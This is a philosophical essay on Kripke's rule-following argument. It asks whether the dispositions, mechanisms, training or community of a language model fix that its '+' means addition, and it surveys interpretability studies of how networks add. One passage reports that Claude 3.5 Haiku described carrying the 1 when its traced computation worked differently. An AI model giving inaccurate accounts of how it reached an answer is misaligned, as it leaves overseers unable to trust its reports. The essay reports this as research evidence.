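In his 1982 book, Kripke imagines someone who answers the sceptic by saying that she is, in effect, a machine whose workings embody addition. He developed his objections in a 1984 lecture, which *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) reconstructs from a transcript. The lecture criticises functionalism, the view that mental states resemble the steps of a computer program, which different kinds of machine can carry out. For example, a mechanical adder and an electronic adder can both carry a 1, the first by turning a gear and the second by sending a pulse.

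Kripke objects first that a physical machine has limited memory. This matters more for some functions than for others, and the lecture explains why finite automata can add but cannot multiply. To add, an automaton needs only two states, carry and no carry, and someone to feed it one pair of digits at a time from the right. To multiply 10ⁿ by itself, it would have to write 2n zeros and then a 1. It can write the first n zeros while it reads the zeros of the inputs, but then it has to store how many are left to write, and n may be larger than its number of states. So limited memory alone does not stop a machine from adding numbers of any length, as long as the digits keep coming and the machine never wears out.

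Real machines sometimes malfunction and eventually break down for good, so their outputs always fit more than one function. Burgess's example is "nultiplication", which gives the product of two numbers when both are below N and zero otherwise, where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe.

A natural reply is that the machine would give the true product if it did not malfunction. Kripke's response, which Burgess considers the most crucial point in the lecture, is that an object malfunctions if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and nothing in a physical description of the object specifies what that is. At most, an object has the physical property of malfunctioning *relative to a program*. The same device may be a faulty implementation of multiplication and a perfect implementation of nultiplication. We overlook this because people designed our machines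 and we know which programs they had in mind, but a machine that "just fell from the sky" would have no designer to consult.

### Stabler's wire

Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a minor elaboration of the standard account of physical computation avoids Kripke's objections without circularity. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, discusses Stabler's example of a simple conductor. Voltage pulses go in at one end and come out at the other, and n pulses stand for the number n. The laws of physics guarantee that as many pulses come out as went in, if nothing intervenes and the conductor works as it should. Stabler concludes that the conductor computes the identity function, f(n) = n.

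Ramos-Díaz supposes that the wire can carry at most ten pulses and transmits nothing if more arrive. He defines a rival function, "quidentity", which returns n for inputs up to ten and 0 for larger ones. People on Earth might call the wire a limited device for identity, while people on another planet, who use quidentity where we use identity, might call it an excellent device for quidentity. Ramos-Díaz argues that no physical fact about the wire makes either group right. Physics may explain why the wire transmits nothing above ten pulses, for instance because the copper overheats, but that explanation does not establish whether this is a failure.

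If silence stands for the number 0, the wire's behaviour fits quidentity better than identity, because it matches quidentity for every input but matches identity only for inputs up to ten. To interpret the wire as computing identity, one has to treat the silence as a missing answer. The same question arises when a sum is too long for a language model's context window and the software returns nothing.

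The words "works as it should" seem to be the weak point in Stabler's account, but a physical condition could replace them, such as the copper being intact and below a certain temperature. In that condition, the wire transmits every pulse the same way, however many came before. The account is then no longer circular, but someone still has to answer Guardo's question of why the wire's behaviour when cool should count for more than its behaviour when hot.

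In *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012), Buechner argues that Kripke's refutation of functionalism is a corollary of his arguments against dispositionalism. If Buechner is right, examining a machine's internal mechanism would reveal more dispositions, those of its parts, and we would have to ask the same questions about them.

Hilary Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996) argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that this is wrong, because a system implements an automaton only if its causal structure matches the automaton's, including the steps it would take with other inputs. This requirement also helps rule out some of Kripke's rivals to addition. For example, a version of quaddition that departs from addition after a million columns requires extra states for counting columns, so a machine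 without those states does not implement it. The sceptic can still call the machine a defective quadder whose counter is missing, but he then needs a reason to think that it should have one.

Ramos-Díaz draws a much larger conclusion, that human reasoning goes beyond the physical. He argues that no physical system follows a mathematical rule in virtue of its physical properties alone, whereas people evidently do follow such rules. A physicalist can reply that Ramos-Díaz looks only at the device itself, and that its history and users are physical too. She could also say that the wire computes a partial function, defined for up to ten pulses and undefined for more. This describes the wire completely, but it does not help with addition, which has a value for every pair of numbers. It works better for functions with only finitely many inputs.

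### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. They record the activity of its neurons, the small units that combine incoming numbers and pass on a result. They may also switch off some neurons (ablation) or replace their activity with activity recorded on a different input (patching). If the answers change as predicted, the researchers have evidence that they understand what those neurons do.

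*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known analysis of this kind. The researchers trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, as on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs (113 × 113) and tested it on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

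The network turns each number a into angles of the form wa, where w is 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines the angles for the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry, such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score, which is approximately a weighted sum of

cos(w(a + b − c))

over five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the right answer, all five cosines equal 1. One value of k would not be enough. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost as high as the right one. With all five values weighted equally, that answer scores only about 1.4 out of 5.

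The network did much worse when Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five waves from the scores. Removing everything except these waves reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%, so the rest of the network's activity had been making its performance slightly worse.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the network's training as a move from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". The network did learn a method that works for pairs outside its training data. But the method is for a circle with 113 positions, and the network has no input for 113 or any larger number.

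### What remains when every pair can be checked

The finitude problem disappears for this network. If it answers all 12,769 pairs correctly, its dispositions match exactly one function on those pairs, and there are no other pairs on which a rival function could differ. A researcher can check the whole table in seconds, with no idealisation.

The error problem remains. Imagine a second network that gets 12,768 pairs right but always answers 5 to 100 + 50. Its dispositions fit a function that matches modular addition except at this pair better than they fit modular addition itself. Studying the mechanism helps here. Suppose five waves produce all the correct answers, and a leftover memorised answer overrides them for this pair. Researchers can find the waves in the weights without a list of correct answers, because the waves stand out as a few strong regular patterns. They can then use trigonometry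 to work out that the waves alone would give 37.

This improves on Millière and Rathkopf's suggested test for interference, which no one could apply without first having a standard of success. But it still does not explain why the waves, rather than the whole network, should fix what "+" refers to. Training also produced the memorised answer, which is stored in the same weights.

Another problem is what the machine's numerals stand for. Burgess notes that, strictly speaking, whether a device malfunctions depends on which program we take it to implement and on how we take it to implement that program. For example, if a device adds the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 modulo 4, and we rename them 1, 2, 4 and 3, in that order, then 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 3. This is correct for multiplication modulo 5, and the same holds for the other fifteen pairs. Even when we know the full table and mechanism, whether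 the device adds or multiplies depends on what its numerals stand for, so an account of "+" based only on the machine's internals has to assume an answer.

Networks can also compute the same modular sums in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. Some used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the Clock because it adds angles. Others used what the paper calls the Pizza, which finds the midpoint of the two numbers on the circle and works out which pair of opposite slices contains it. On an ordinary clock, for example, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both come to 4. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8, directly opposite, so both midpoints fall in the same pair of slices.

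The Pizza method fails for numbers opposite each other on the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles on which the numbers are arranged differently. One Pizza network got 32.8% of all pairs right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while a Clock network with three circles got them all right.

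It would be strange to say that "+" refers to different functions in the two kinds of network just because the networks calculate differently. The algorithm matters for reference only if it helps settle which function "+" refers to. In the Pizza network, no single circle computes modular addition, so a researcher who identified the mechanism with one of its circles would get the wrong function.

The two methods may not really be different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For instance, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to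 a set of similar candidates, and together the groups single out one. So two networks may share an algorithm at one level of description but not at another.

### How language models add small numbers

Language models learn arithmetic from text, along with everything else, and their mechanisms are messier. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models with about six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. All three represent a number as a point on a kind of helix. One component grows steadily with the number, and others repeat in circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle with period 10 returns to the same place for 7, 17 and 27, so it tracks the last digit.

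Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock. In GPT-J, the middle layers bring the two helices together at the last token and build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Patching supported this account, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the exact computation that combines the two helices.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They studied four models on problems whose numbers each fit in one token, which for Llama 3 8B means numbers up to 1,000. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of these neurons by simple patterns, such as firing when the first number is even or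 when the result lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and for 226 − 68 the combined effect of many such neurons gives 158 the highest score.

When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one kind of pattern, accuracy on problems with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less. On problems the model got wrong, the relevant neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer, though there were no fewer of them.

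In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a similar combination of rough and exact methods when they traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the approximate size of the sum. Another uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described adding the units and carrying the 1. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it produced the answer.

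The most detailed results come from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They found that Llama 3.1 8B relies heavily on 28 neurons in one layer to do addition. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of the same kind in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the neurons in each group jointly indicate the sum's position on a circle.

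The model uses the same neurons for questions that contain no plus sign. When asked which month is six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching the internal state from the August question into an unrelated sum, which often made the model answer "14".

The model answers many questions of this kind wrongly, especially those where the count runs past December, such as which month is twenty months after October. When Feucht and colleagues patched the internal states from the wrongly answered questions into sums, the model gave the correct number, such as 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but converted the result into the wrong month, a distinction that an account based only on its answers would leave out.

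These findings conflict less than they seem to. A neuron that fires when the sum ends in 5 can be described as a heuristic on its own or as part of a circle with other neurons of the same period. Nikankin and colleagues think the circles are only one part of a more complex mechanism. All four studies concern short sums that the model answers without written steps.

### What the mechanisms imply for larger sums

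If the mechanism is to replace idealisation, it must determine what happens beyond the tested sums. A carry procedure that repeats the same operation in every column would do this most clearly. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) provides a way to look for one. It analyses each column by its digit sum, the incoming carry and the correct resulting digit, and infers which digit sum and carry the model was using when it chose its own digit. If the same internal machinery handled these values in every column, it would be obvious how to extend the procedure beyond the tested sums.

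Networks do not always work like that. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Quirke and Barez found that transformers split long addition into parallel streams, one for each digit position, with different algorithms for different positions. A network with streams for five positions has no mechanism that could simply continue to a sixth. This may be one reason the small models that Barman and colleagues tested failed just beyond the lengths they had trained on.

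The method in Claude 3.5 Haiku does not extend very far either. Suppose its rough estimate is always within 4% of the true sum. For a sum of 95, the possible answers run from 92 to 98, and only one of them ends in 5. For a sum of 9,500, they run from 9,120 to 9,880, and 77 of them end in 0. The model would then need more than its two paths, one for the rough estimate and one for the last digit.

A heuristic tied to a range of results, such as 150 to 180, has no obvious extension beyond that range. A neuron that responds to even numbers does, since it could in principle respond to all of them. But even if every part of a mechanism has a natural extension, the extended parts may together compute the wrong function. The periods of the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B all divide 100, so these neurons cannot distinguish 14 from 114. When Feucht and colleagues patched the state for August into a sum,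 the model sometimes did answer "114". The 28 neurons would compute addition modulo 100 if they were extended indefinitely on their own.

The model as a whole does better than that, so something else must supply the hundreds. Feucht and colleagues suspect that they missed some neurons with longer periods, and the helix Kantamneni and Tegmark describe has a component that keeps growing. But then the function the mechanism computes depends on which parts of the network we include in it. If researchers include parts until the result is addition, they are again using the expected answer to decide what the mechanism is.

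None of this shows that a language model's "+" refers to something other than addition. People also memorise many small sums, and a child who remembers that 7 + 5 is 12 can use this fact in long addition. When a model writes out its working, its heuristics for short sums can play the same role by supplying the result of each step. On Warren's view, the composite disposition for a long sum depends on how those steps are linked. The mechanism that links them involves the written text as well as the network, and the studies of short sums do not describe it.

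### Whether "the same mechanism" has a quus-like reading

Suppose researchers found a carry procedure and nothing in the network that counted columns. One could then say that "+" refers to the function that results from continuing the same mechanism forever. The sceptic will ask what counts as the same mechanism. He could define a mechanism as "quame" if it carries in the usual way up to the millionth column and drops every carry after that.

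The dispositionalist can reply as in the case of the slow adder. She can point to the physical system, in which nothing responds to the column number, so she does not need the word "same".

A mechanism in this physical sense is a particular set of weights, and continuing it means running those weights on longer inputs. The result would very probably not be addition, for the reasons given earlier, such as the dilution of attention. To get addition, researchers have to continue the algorithm and ignore the details of how the weights carry it out. But an algorithm is a description that leaves things out, and McCracken and colleagues' result shows how much can depend on the level of detail. A description that leaves out the dilution gives addition, whereas one that includes it gives a function that is wrong more and more often as the sums get longer. Both descriptions can be accurate for short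 sums.

Feucht and colleagues wrote down a simple causal model in which the network computes a sum and then converts it into an answer, and tested whether swapping internal states changed the output as the causal model predicted. Suppose we replace "sum" in the causal model with "quum", using a version of quaddition that differs from addition only when a number exceeds 1,000. All the inputs in these experiments were far smaller, so both versions make the same predictions and pass the tests equally well. Interventions on a network's internal states are much stronger evidence of *how* it computes than its answers alone, but they too confirm a description only for the cases tested.

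The absence of any component that detects numbers above 1,000 could count against the rival description. Researchers might establish this absence from the weights, though doing so would be very hard for a large model, since a component may stay inactive until the right input arrives. The finding would also exclude only rivals whose threshold the network could reach. If numbers above the threshold are too long to fit in the context window, the sceptic's function does not require a detector, because the network never has to process them.

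### A machine that nobody programmed

Kripke's machines had designers who knew which program they wanted. Nobody wrote the addition algorithm in a language model. Its developers chose a network design, a body of text and a training objective, and interpretability researchers later had to discover how the result adds. If an accountant's calculator drops a carry, its manual shows that this is a fault. No comparable document describes how the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B ought to behave. In this respect, the model resembles the machine that fell from the sky. (Its developers did want something from it, and perhaps the training objective can stand in for a designer's intentions.)

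The lack of a designer is less of a disadvantage for a dispositionalist than it seems. She wants to explain reference without relying on anyone's intentions, so she could not have used the calculator's manual anyway. Kripke also thought his argument applied to the human brain, which has no designer whose intentions we know. If a model's "+" refers to nothing because nobody wrote its algorithm, then by the same reasoning a person's "+" refers to nothing either.

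A learned model is better placed than Kripke's machine in another respect. Developers can copy its weights exactly and run them on other hardware. If one computer gives a different answer from the rest because its chip is damaged, engineers can identify the fault by comparing its computation with the one the weights specify. They do not need to know what "+" means, or even that the model does arithmetic. This makes it clear what counts as a breakdown relative to a program, with the weights as the program. What counts as correct multiplication on the chip may still depend on the chip's designers, but the addition that the model learned is a separate matter.

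This notion of a breakdown does not exclude all the errors that the dispositionalist needs to exclude. It excludes answers that a damaged chip produces, but a model that drops a carry on undamaged hardware is doing exactly what its weights require. If the weights produce "28" for "19 + 19", then "28" is the correct output relative to those weights. Calling it a mistake requires comparing the model with a different program, one for addition, and the weights alone do not determine that this is the program to use.

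## What training, community and naturalness could add

If a model's weights do not determine which function counts as correct, something outside the weights might. Training favoured some answers over others, the model learned "+" from people who already used it, and addition may be a more suitable referent than quaddition. A dispositionalist could add any of these facts to her account, or she could find that they largely determine reference and that dispositions contribute little. Some philosophers conclude instead that nobody can explain reference in other terms.

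### What training selected for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. On the dominant theory of biological functions, pumping is its function because hearts exist today as a result of past hearts' pumping, while the noise contributed nothing. Teleosemantics extends this idea to representation. It holds that a state of a system represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state persists because carrying the information brought success in the past, through natural selection or learning. For example, certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges, which helped animals find food. When an optical illusion makes the cells respond to an edge that does not exist, they misrepresent, because they fail to do what selection favoured them for doing.

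This suggests defining normal conditions as those in which a mechanism does what explains its persistence. The definition allows for mechanisms that usually go wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed attack. An alarm that is false nine times out of ten can still represent predators. Likewise, a model that gets most 1,000-digit sums wrong could have a mechanism whose function is to give the sum.

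The definition also handles Smith, who never carries and whose "28" met all of Warren's conditions. Suppose her teachers accepted "25" for 12 + 13 and rejected "28" for 19 + 19. Her method survived because of the answers they accepted, all of which were sums. Her "28" is then a failure, even though nothing interferes with her and she gives it every time. The definition also provides a reply to the privilege argument, since the favoured dispositions are those whose past success explains why the mechanism exists.

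Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, discuss an imaginary network called SmartCredit, which outputs "550" as the credit score of a woman named Lucie. A list of the calculations in its ten layers of 128 neurons does not explain why the output is about credit. Its training explains more, because the developers repeatedly scored the network on how closely it matched the ratings that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's political affiliation or favourite films.

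Cappelen and Dever use teleology for a narrow purpose, to explain how SmartCredit can ascribe a property to Lucie as well as refer to her and to the property. They do not apply it to arithmetic. But they ask where an AI system's purpose comes from, and their three candidates, among which they do not choose, have different consequences for "+":

- The purpose may come from the designers' intentions. These favour addition, but an account that relies on them is not reductive.
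- It may come from whatever corresponds to survival for the system. For a language model, this could be the process by which training keeps some weights and changes others.
- It may belong to the human beings and the AI system together. A shop that relies on a model's totals does well only if they match the goods on its shelves.

Training is the most useful candidate for a reductive account. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it can give a model the right kind of function in two ways. One way is through human feedback. After the initial training on text, developers often have people rank the model's answers, partly on truthfulness, and then adjust the weights to make highly ranked answers more probable. A state that helped the model give true answers acquires the function of tracking the facts that made them true.

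Their other argument, which they call more controversial, is about the initial training, in which the model only predicts text. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, which developed an internal record of the board. When researchers changed the owner of a piece in that record, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

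Both arguments extend to "+", which appears in neither. The 28 neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses for addition presumably survived training because they helped it to predict totals. But the training text contains people's mistakes. If the author of a passage wrote "68 + 57 = 115", a model that completes the sum with "115" has predicted the next token correctly but given a false answer. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's immediate function of predicting tokens from the further functions it serves by doing so, and "115" is a mistake only relative to a further function.

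Teleosemantics conflicts with dispositionalism over a case that Coelho Mollo and Millière call Swamp LLM. Suppose someone fills a network with random weights that happen to match those of a fully trained model. The two networks would answer every question alike. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the random network's states represent nothing, because it has no history that makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Even brief further training could begin to change that. (An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, since its weights derive from the original's training.) If they are right, systems with identical dispositions can differ in what they refer to, so dispositions do not fix reference, however much we idealise them. A dispositionalist who appeals to history to account for mistakes must therefore give up the account's central claim.

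### A finite record of rewards

Jerry Fodor objected that history leaves open what a state represents. In Cappelen and Dever's summary of his example, a frog snaps at flies, which are the only small, dark flying things around it. Catching flies and catching small, dark flying things therefore contributed equally to its ancestors' survival, so nothing in their history determines which of the two the frog represents.

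The same is true of sums. Suppose that no number in a model's training had more than 10,000 digits, and take a version of quaddition that differs from addition only above that length. Every answer that training rewarded was then both the sum and the quum. The mechanism persists because it gave sums, but it is equally true that it persists because it gave quums. An automatic grader does not solve the problem. It could also mark longer sums, but only the marks it actually gave shaped the weights. It is also a finite machine, so we can ask what its own "+" refers to.

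Coelho Mollo and Millière set such worries aside in a footnote. They regard theories of representation as scientific theories, meant to explain, and so think that philosophical doubts about determinacy are misguided. That is reasonable for their purpose, which is to show that a model's states can be about the world at all. But whether "+" refers to addition or to a close rival is a question about determinacy. A scientist would explain the model's success by saying that it gives sums. Since the rival explanation fits the record equally well, she would be choosing hers because it is simpler, and a dispositionalist would have to show that simplicity is relevant to reference.

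More data might help if there were no limit to how much a model could receive. The theory of learning in the limit studies learners that receive an endless series of examples and can revise their hypothesis after each one. A learner succeeds if it eventually settles on the right hypothesis, even if it never confirms that the hypothesis is right. Suppose the examples come either from addition or from some version of quaddition, in order of size. A learner can start with addition and switch to the matching version of quaddition if an answer ever differs from the sum. Whichever function produces the examples, this learner reaches the right hypothesis with at most one revision.

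Barman and colleagues discuss the corresponding method for statements about all numbers, in which the learner accepts the statement until it meets a counterexample. They argue that this does not answer Kripke. The method works only if the terms in the hypothesis keep the same meaning as the examples grow, which the sceptic disputes. If the learner's hypothesis is "the answer is always the sum", he will ask what makes "sum" mean sum and not quum.

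Their reply is sound. A simpler difficulty is that no model receives an endless series of examples. At any point in a real training run, the examples support addition and a quaddition that differs from it only far beyond them equally, and the learner favours addition only because it guesses addition first. Barman and colleagues also report a formal result that a learner cannot learn such universal statements with one change of mind if what it has seen makes all continuations outside the training range about equally probable. Real networks do assign some continuations higher probability than others, but the training data alone do not explain why.

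### Kripke's sceptical solution

A child's arithmetic lessons are as finite as a model's training, but other people go on correcting her afterwards. Kripke relies on this correction in the "sceptical solution" he constructs for Wittgenstein. On this solution, no fact about Jones makes it true that he means addition by "+", but we may still say that he does if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and if his mistakes look like attempts at our procedure. An answer of "5" to "68 + 57" would be too bizarre to count as such an attempt. Saying so is useful because it tells us whom we can rely on, as when someone who wants to buy five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

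By this test, Smith probably adds badly. The leading models add well, since they get most long sums right. But the sceptical solution replaces the dispositional account rather than repairing it, because it gives up the search for a fact that makes "+" refer to addition.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an objection, pressed by Boghossian and others, to two ways of accepting that there are no facts about meaning. On the first, statements like "Jones means addition" are all false but useful, as long as we make them only in the right circumstances. This requires a difference between following that restriction and breaking it, which someone who denies all facts about following rules has also denied. On the second, the statements do not describe facts and work more like "Let's write a fugue!". But that sentence also has correct and incorrect uses. It may be correct for Glenn to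 say it when he plans to write a fugue. Or it may be correct before a certain day when he plans to write a fugue, and after that when he plans to write a novel. Something has to rule out the second condition, and the sceptic can deny that any fact about Glenn or his community does so.

George Wilson avoids this objection by reading Kripke as rejecting only facts that establish a word's standard of correctness in advance. The encyclopedia quotes Wilson's own view that what we mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". This is plausible for a word like "planet", which astronomers have redefined. But nobody will ever compute most sums, so time will not settle which answers to them are correct.

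### The dispositions of a whole community

An appeal to community could also answer Kripke more directly, by holding that "+" refers to the function that users of "+" agree on. Berg's criticism of dispositionalism suggests this view, since communal agreement was his example of a standard of correctness. The view handles individual mistakes better. Smith's "28" is wrong because nearly everyone else answers "38", and a model's dropped carry is wrong for the same reason, whatever the model's own dispositions.

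But a community's dispositions are finite too. If eight billion people each added one column per second for a hundred years without a break, and combined their work, they would complete about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ columns. A version of quaddition that departs from addition only for numbers with more than 10²⁰ digits would match every answer they could give. Computers would raise this limit but not remove it. A whole community may also tend to make the same mistake, so the error problem can return. To call the majority's answer wrong, the dispositionalist would have to appeal to what people would say after further checking, which again requires an account of ideal conditions.

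### Reference borrowed from human speakers

A community may explain why a model's "+" refers to whatever its users' "+" refers to, even if it cannot explain how "+" came to refer to addition. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defend a view of this kind in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), arguing that the text a model learns from has a history that connects it with things in the world, and that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never been near it, but they can talk about it because they learned the phrase from others. The chain leads back to people who handled the material, and a language model would be another link in it.

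If a model borrows the reference of "+" from human speakers, its own skill at adding is almost irrelevant to what its "+" refers to. Putnam could refer to elms although he could not tell them from beeches, and a small model that fails on 16-digit sums could refer to addition in the same way. But the model's reference then depends on what human speakers mean by "+", and their own mistakes and limits still call that into question. Borrowed reference therefore replaces the dispositional account of the model's "+" without answering Kripke's original question about people.

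It is also unclear what it takes to join the chain. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that an appeal to history can make reference look like no more than a line from the model's output back through the training data to a human use. In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, an octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and then cuts the cable and replies to each castaway itself. Many people feel that the octopus means nothing by "coconut", although it got the word from people who have seen coconuts.

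Philosophers often say that a person joins such a chain by intending to use a word as her teachers did, but a reductive account cannot appeal to that intention. Training may provide a substitute, since it penalised the model whenever its predictions departed from what people wrote. Besides a chain, Coelho Mollo and Millière require a history that gives the model's states their functions. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with them that a direct connection with things in the world is what matters here, but thinks the problem of how a model gets one is still unsolved.

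Others deny that a model joins human practice. According to *Asymmetric Communication*, only the human receiver enforces correctness, only humans are accountable for a model's output, and the output's standing depends entirely on what people do with it. To take part in the practice, a model would have to be open to challenge and sanction, and bear the consequences when others stopped trusting it. No test of its behaviour could show that it met these conditions, because they concern its position among others. Future institutions could perhaps give machines such a position. Barman and colleagues similarly contrast a speaker, whom others hold to a rule within an ongoing practice, with a model under test, which is compared only with a frozen record of judgements about fixed cases.

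The contrast is weaker outside tests. Users correct chatbots in conversation, and developers can use those corrections to train the next version. A defender of the asymmetry would reply that this is only causal influence and doesn't make the model accountable, but reference may not require accountability. If people count "125" as right and "115" as wrong when a model outputs them, then its "+" has correct and incorrect uses, as the "+" key on a pocket calculator does. That is enough for someone checking an invoice, but Coelho Mollo and Millière call such meaning extrinsic because it depends on interpreters. The dispositionalist wanted facts about the model that would make its "+" refer to addition even without interpreters.

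### Whether addition is the more natural function

David Lewis's account of naturalness in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) would rule out even the most distant versions of quaddition. He held that some properties are more natural than others, roughly because the things that have them really resemble one another. Having unit charge is perfectly natural, being green is less natural, and being "grue" (green before a certain time and blue afterwards) is less natural still. Lewis thought that natural properties are more eligible to be what people mean. An interpretation has to fit the speaker's use of a word, and if several interpretations fit, the one with the most natural referent is correct. Continuing to add when the numbers get large is going on in the same way, whereas "quadding is worse by a disjunction".

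Adding naturalness repairs the dispositional account without replacing it. Dispositions still mainly determine what the system's arithmetic refers to, and naturalness chooses between the interpretations they leave open, as a solution to the finitude problem must. Lewis also needed naturalness for his theory of the laws of nature, so he did not invent it just for this purpose.

Boghossian, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both properties and mathematical functions. Two green leaves resemble each other in a way that a green leaf and a blue flower do not, but it is much harder to say how ⟨68, 57, 125⟩ resembles ⟨2, 2, 4⟩ in a way that ⟨68, 57, 5⟩ does not.

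Counting the clauses in a definition does not help. Let ⊗ be the function that gives 5 if both numbers are below 57 and their sum otherwise. Someone who learned ⊕ (quaddition) and ⊗ first could define addition like this:

x + y = x ⊕ y, if x and y are both less than 57
x + y = x ⊗ y, otherwise

For that person, addition is the function with the extra clause. Nelson Goodman, who invented "grue", made the same point about colours.

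The length of the shortest computer program for a function is a better measure, but it only partly helps Lewis. If the shortest program for addition in some programming language has k binary digits, then fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs are at most that long. So in any language, all but finitely many versions of quaddition are more complex than addition. But a language with a built-in command for one version can make that version simpler than addition, and the sceptic needs only one such version. Lewis could say that such a language is unnatural, but he would then be assuming the standard of naturalness for functions that Boghossian could not find.

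The verdict on Smith is also uncertain. Addition seems a more natural function on numbers than addition without carrying, which depends on writing numbers in base ten, but leaving out the carry is a simpler procedure for handling digits. Her answers fit the function without carries much better, so Lewis would have to say how far naturalness can outweigh fit.

According to the encyclopedia, critics also point out that people know what they mean by "+" without first working out which interpretation of their past use is simplest. If naturalness helps to determine what they mean, it is hard to explain how they know it. This objection matters less for a model than for a person, because engineers have no such direct knowledge of what a model's "+" refers to and would expect to infer it.

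Training methods also favour some functions over others, but this bias is not naturalness in Lewis's sense. The bias is a cause of the model's answers, while Lewis's principle concerns which interpretation of those answers is correct, whatever caused them. Barman and colleagues, for example, describe the code that marked digit positions for Qwen3-0.6B as a bias that constrains how the model extends its finite examples. Knowing about such a bias helps us predict the model's answers, and so learn more about its dispositions, but gives us no information about sums that are too long for the model to answer.

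The learner's bias may even favour the wrong function. The preference for simple networks in Huang and colleagues' theory does not guarantee addition at every length, and real training may favour functions that agree with addition on short sums but differ from it on longer ones. In that case, if the bias fixed reference, "+" would refer to one of those functions. The dispositionalist could choose another measure of simplicity, on which addition is simpler than its rivals, but she would need a reason for choosing it other than that it favours addition.

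### Taking meaning as basic

Non-reductionists expect all such attempts to fail. Barry Stroud, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we cannot explain meaning "from outside", without supposing that the speaker already means or understands something. Boghossian concludes from the finitude problem that if a speaker definitely means addition, this fact does not supervene on any non-semantic facts, so someone exactly like her in every other respect might mean something else. Other non-reductionists do not draw this stronger conclusion.

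Kripke objected that any finite state we can conceive of could be interpreted in a quus-like way. John McDowell replies that this objection assumes whatever is in a speaker's mind needs an interpretation before it can separate right answers from wrong ones. Alexander Miller adds that a person trained in a practice can apply its rules directly, without further inference. But Miller describes the training and the practice in terms that presuppose meaning, so an engineer cannot use his account to find out whether a model's training was of the relevant kind.

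Hannah Ginsborg takes a position between the two camps, holding that a person means something by a word if she is disposed to use it in certain ways and takes those uses to be appropriate, even if she has not first grasped a rule. A child who continues "2, 4, 6, 8" with "10" may think "10" ought to come next, although she could not state any rule that requires it. Ginsborg treats this sense of appropriateness as basic, and counts a use as correct if the speaker is disposed to regard it as appropriate.

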